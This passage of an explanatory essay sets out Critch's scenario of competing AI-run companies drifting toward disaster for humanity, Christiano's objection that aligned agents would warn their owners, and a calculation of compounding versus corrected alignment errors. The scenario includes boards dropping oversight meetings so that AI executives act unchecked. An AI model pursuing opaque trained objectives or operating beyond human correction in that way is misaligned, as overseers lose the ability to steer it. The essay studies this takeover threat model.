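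In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the first, companies switched to digital currencies because banks were too slow, but in a third, some banks automate to keep up with them. All three versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. He describes this pressure as a control loop. When one company slows down, competition keeps favoring faster production, like a thermostat that turns the heating back on when a room cools.

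He recommends easing this pressure and creating more cooperative ways for agents to interact. He also wants individual agents to have strong preferences against harming humanity, and considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He does not think all such processes are bad, since competition between AI regulators might protect people in a similarly robust way.

### Would well-aligned agents stop it?

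Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story depends on what the agents want. Suppose the AI running each company is aligned, meaning it tries to do what the owners want. Competition would still push the company to produce and invest a great deal, but it wouldn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An aligned AI could explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work to secure them, just as it would secure electricity for its factories.

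Christiano also thinks that companies could preserve human values while losing very little efficiency, and so remain competitive. In his view, the disaster therefore requires either agents that are misaligned in the ordinary sense or a specific failure to cooperate, which the story doesn't explain.

Critch's three versions of the story don't answer this objection. They change which jobs AI takes over first and what the banks do, but in each one the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training. To show that the outcome doesn't depend on the agents, he would also have to vary their objectives.

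In the discussion that followed, Critch described how even highly aligned companies might reach that outcome. At first, each board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

Critch added that alignment is a matter of degree, and that tiny shortfalls can compound. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what people value, 10,000 decisions in a row would preserve only 37% of it. But this calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If each decision added an error of 0.01 percentage points, but a check before each decision removed half of the accumulated error, the total would never exceed 0.02 percentage points.

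The dispute is therefore largely about whether competition would eliminate the checks. Christiano expects aligned AI to face much the same coordination problems as people, and to help solve them. Critch expects companies to need substantial new bargaining methods to avoid the outcome. Knowing how strong the competition is can't settle this, because the answer also depends on whether the agents would warn their owners and could make agreements that their rivals would trust.

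Researchers could test a small version of the claim by keeping a market's rules fixed and replacing the agents. The experiment that paired seven pricing algorithms with one another did something similar. Competition usually pushed prices down to cost whichever algorithms took part, but not always.
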